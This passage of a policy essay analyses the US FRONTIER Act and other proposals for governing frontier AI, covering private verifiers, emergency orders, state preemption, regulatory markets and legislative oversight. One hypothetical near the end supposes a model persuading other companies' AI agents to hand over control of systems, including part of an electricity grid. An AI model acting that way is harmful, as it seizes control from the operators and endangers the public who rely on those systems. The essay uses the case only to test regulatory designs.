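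A legislature may choose either view, and Congress would be choosing openly if it passed this definition. But the bill doesn't specify how to compare deaths with economic growth, or how sure anyone must be of future benefits. The private verifiers would have to work that out for each developer, under regulations from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

The bill itself also does not forbid releasing a model that fails. The verifier recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it has done or intends to do. The fines of up to $1 million a day are for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports. The under secretary could write rules on when corrections become compulsory, so the scheme's strength would depend on an official who could be dismissed at will.

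Under the bill, the commerce secretary could stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The order could cover a model that the developer used only internally, as well as later models trained on its outputs, and the maximum penalty would rise to $10 million a day. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a bold secretary might stop any model that was already materially dangerous, while a reluctant one could wait for signs of an attack.

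The bill is much better at exposing an unjustified order than an unjustified failure to act. The secretary has to give reasons for a final order, defend it at a hearing if the developer asks for one, and notify Congress within three days. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary doesn't have to explain a decision not to act. The regular reports to Congress would list orders but not rejected referrals. State attorneys general who opted in would receive some of the verifiers' reports and might raise the alarm. A simpler fix would be to require the secretary to report every referral and its outcome to Congress.

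Other parts of the bill would let officials relax its rules but not tighten them. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it. As algorithms improved, developers could build models below the threshold that were as capable as those above it, and officials, unlike the European Commission, would have no power to bring those models under the law.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill depends heavily on the office of under secretary but creates it in one line of the definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, so Congress would give up one of the few protections it can still offer. In November Trahan proposed revisions that would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. That office could have the staff to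 do the work, but it would still answer to the secretary.

### What would the states lose?

The earlier draft would have preempted for three years state laws on the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would preempt only rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but its preemption has no expiry date, so Congress would no longer have to revisit the question after three years.

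The bill's wording is also open to dispute. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. According to the LessWrong essay, this bars new state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the clause targets existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the current text, judges would have to decide whether "new" meant newer than the federal act or additional to it.

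State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* warned that, under the June draft, the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The FRONTIER Act keeps that rule. The rule spares a developer from having to fight several cases over the same conduct, but a federal attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could bring a weak case to hold up a state's stronger one.

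Two other proposals show why lawmakers need to decide who acts in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to the announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, it could be unclear which department was in charge during an emergency.

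OpenAI has proposed requiring the Commerce Department's center to test every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the center couldn't block a model, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore have almost no effect. If the law required permission to release a model, the same shortage would delay the release, and the developer would have a good reason to lobby for a larger budget for the evaluator.

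### Could private regulators compete?

The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers resemble a third option besides a legislature and a public safety body. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments choose the outcomes and let private regulators compete to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a government-licensed private regulator, which would write detailed rules for its clients and check that they followed them. The government would monitor the regulators' results and punish those that failed.

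Clark and Hadfield distinguish this proposal from self-regulation, in which companies choose the goals themselves. It goes further than ordinary auditing, because the private regulators would invent new methods and profit if those methods worked better or cost less. One reason for the proposal is that a market might draw talent and investment that governments can't afford into regulation. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the whole budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion.

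Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for its flexibility. Congress wouldn't have to write a particular testing method into law, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer that could try all five in secret would get at least one approval 67% of the time. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder because every assessment goes to the government at the same time as to the developer. But a developer could still hire the verifier with the most lenient reputation. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. Banks paid the agencies to rate their products, and the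 agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

A government could remove much of this incentive by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund. The verifiers would then compete for the government's approval instead of the developers' business, and the government would have to pay enough to attract good people.

The problem of measuring regulators' performance is harder to fix. Clark and Hadfield illustrate their model with attacks on the AI in commercial drones, where a government could count crashes and compare the regulators responsible. For catastrophic AI risk, the clearest evidence that a regulator had failed would be a catastrophe. The market would also be tiny, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. A private verifier that lost one of them as a client could lose a fifth of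 its possible business. The Institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent.

There aren't yet enough verifiers for the scheme. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government must therefore do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to verifiers if a healthy market develops. The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports this concern. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. Even if everyone met their deadlines, the first assessments could come eighteen months after the bill became law.

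Under a regulatory market, someone in government would also still have to make the main choice, which is how much risk to accept. If they chose badly, competition between the companies applying that choice would not correct it.

### Strengthening the legislature itself

Congress could keep more of the work if it were better equipped to do it. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee, and Slotkin suggested a joint one. According to Solender, Representative Ted Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House if Democrats won the chamber. They won it in November, so party leaders could create the committee when the new Congress meets in January.

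A select committee's usefulness would depend on its powers. Many such committees can hold hearings and publish reports but can't send a bill to the floor, because the permanent committees keep control of legislation. A committee like that would help more people in Congress understand AI, but it wouldn't make changing a law any quicker. A committee that could also see confidential test results, approve the safety body's budget and bring urgent amendments to a vote would be much more valuable. But the permanent committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction, which they rarely do willingly.

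*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public and industry. It would have six months to produce a first report on the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing, and agreements with other countries, including China. Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, wanted it to start at once so the new Congress would be ready to act by spring.

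Baird's best precedent dates from after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then led, took about six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to adopt it, the 9/11 Commission drew on it, and Congress later put many of the ideas into law. But most legislators already agreed that the government should prevent another attack, and they wanted to know how. On AI, they disagree about how much risk to accept and whether federal law should override the states. A commission can narrow such disagreements, as Warnock's did, but Parliament took six years to vote on Warnock's report, and Baird's commission would include AI developers.

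A commission would be best at helping Congress choose an initial threshold, while a permanent committee would be better at noticing when that threshold had stopped working. Neither could test a model or decide whether it should be released, so both would still need a safety body or something like it.

### Three designs for one rule

For ease of comparison, each division of work below starts from the same rule, that no frontier developer may release a model whose risk of catastrophic harm is unacceptable. Each also requires developers to get permission before release.

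| | Detailed statute | Broad delegation | Shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Legislature | Safety body | Legislature |
| Who chooses the tests and pass marks? | Legislature | Safety body | Safety body, subject to override |
| Who decides about each model? | Officials who apply the listed tests | Safety body | Safety body |
| How can the legislature intervene? | Amend the statute | Amend the statute | Amend the limit, or cancel a test |

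ControlAI's plan is close to a broad delegation, though the law itself would ban some AI abilities outright. The plan would also give the safety body a very wide mandate, since data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, about the capacity of a hundred leading AI chips from 2023. The British embryo law is closer to the shared design, because Parliament fixed the limit and the HFEA handles individual cases.

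An American override would have to account for a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that Congress can't reverse an executive decision without presenting the measure to the president. The nearest existing tool is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each chamber, provided the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. Congress used it successfully once before 2017 and then sixteen times in the next two years, after a new president and a friendly Congress took office. So legislators do use an override when its procedure avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold and the president agrees with them.

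#### A new model shows an unforeseen danger

Suppose a new model passes every established test for biological weapons and hacking, but evaluators discover that it can persuade other companies' AI agents to hand over control of systems, including part of an electricity grid.

Under the detailed statute, the developer has met all the requirements and is entitled to permission. Officials can ask it to wait but can't require it to. Legislators have to pass an amendment, and if that takes longer than the developer will wait, people will be using the model before the law covers it. Britain closed the gap in its cloning law in under three weeks, but Congress still hasn't passed a general safety law for frontier models.

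Under the broad delegation, the safety body can refuse permission the same week because the safeguards are clearly inadequate, which is the strongest argument for this design. But the developer will probably sue, and a judge may doubt that Congress meant such a general phrase to cover a danger nobody had thought of. The body could also overreact, because models often do surprising things and officials with no guidance on acceptable risk could treat each surprise as a reason to refuse.

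The shared design works if the legislature defines a catastrophe by its results, such as the number of deaths, rather than its cause. The body then has clear authority over the new danger even before it has a test for it. It could block the model for 90 days while it wrote one, and renew the block only with a new written finding, as the FRONTIER Act requires of the commerce secretary. Legislators could cancel the new test if they thought it absurd. If the body failed to develop a good test in time, it would have to choose between allowing a model whose danger is unproven and blocking it indefinitely. It would face that choice under any division of powers, but this one would require it to explain its decision every 90 days.

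#### A new majority wants weaker rules

Now suppose an election brings in a government that would accept a one-in-1,000 risk of mass deaths instead of one in 10,000.

Under the detailed statute, a new government that opposes a limit has to change the law in public. In the United States that normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, so the limit may stay in force even if a majority opposes it. Supporters of the limit will call this stability, while the people who won the election will call it obstruction. The government could also leave the statute in place and tell officials not to enforce it.

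Under the broad delegation, an American president can dismiss the commissioners and appoint people who think weaker safeguards are "adequate". The new commissioners would have to give notice, take comments and persuade a court that they had good reasons, which might take a year. But no legislator would have to vote for the higher risk. In Britain, where Parliament can protect such officials, the old commissioners might stay in office until their terms ended. The government would have to wait or pass a law, which it could do fairly quickly with a comfortable majority.

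Under the shared design, the legislature must vote on the limit, but the safety body can still weaken the tests used to apply it. The model discussed earlier, with an estimated risk between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, fails on the highest estimate. If new commissioners switch to the middle of the range, measured in powers of ten, the figure is exactly one in 10,000 and the model passes. The body has then in effect accepted much more risk without any change to the limit. To prevent this, the legislature would have to specify which estimate counts and require the body to publish the results under both the old and new methods whenever it changed a test.

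The new majority could use the override too. The Congressional Review Act forbids an agency to replace a rule that Congress has cancelled with one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law. If developers were free to release models until the body objected, cancelling an important test could leave the public without protection for years. If developers needed permission first, cancelling a required test would leave models unable to qualify for release, so the majority would have to say what should replace it.
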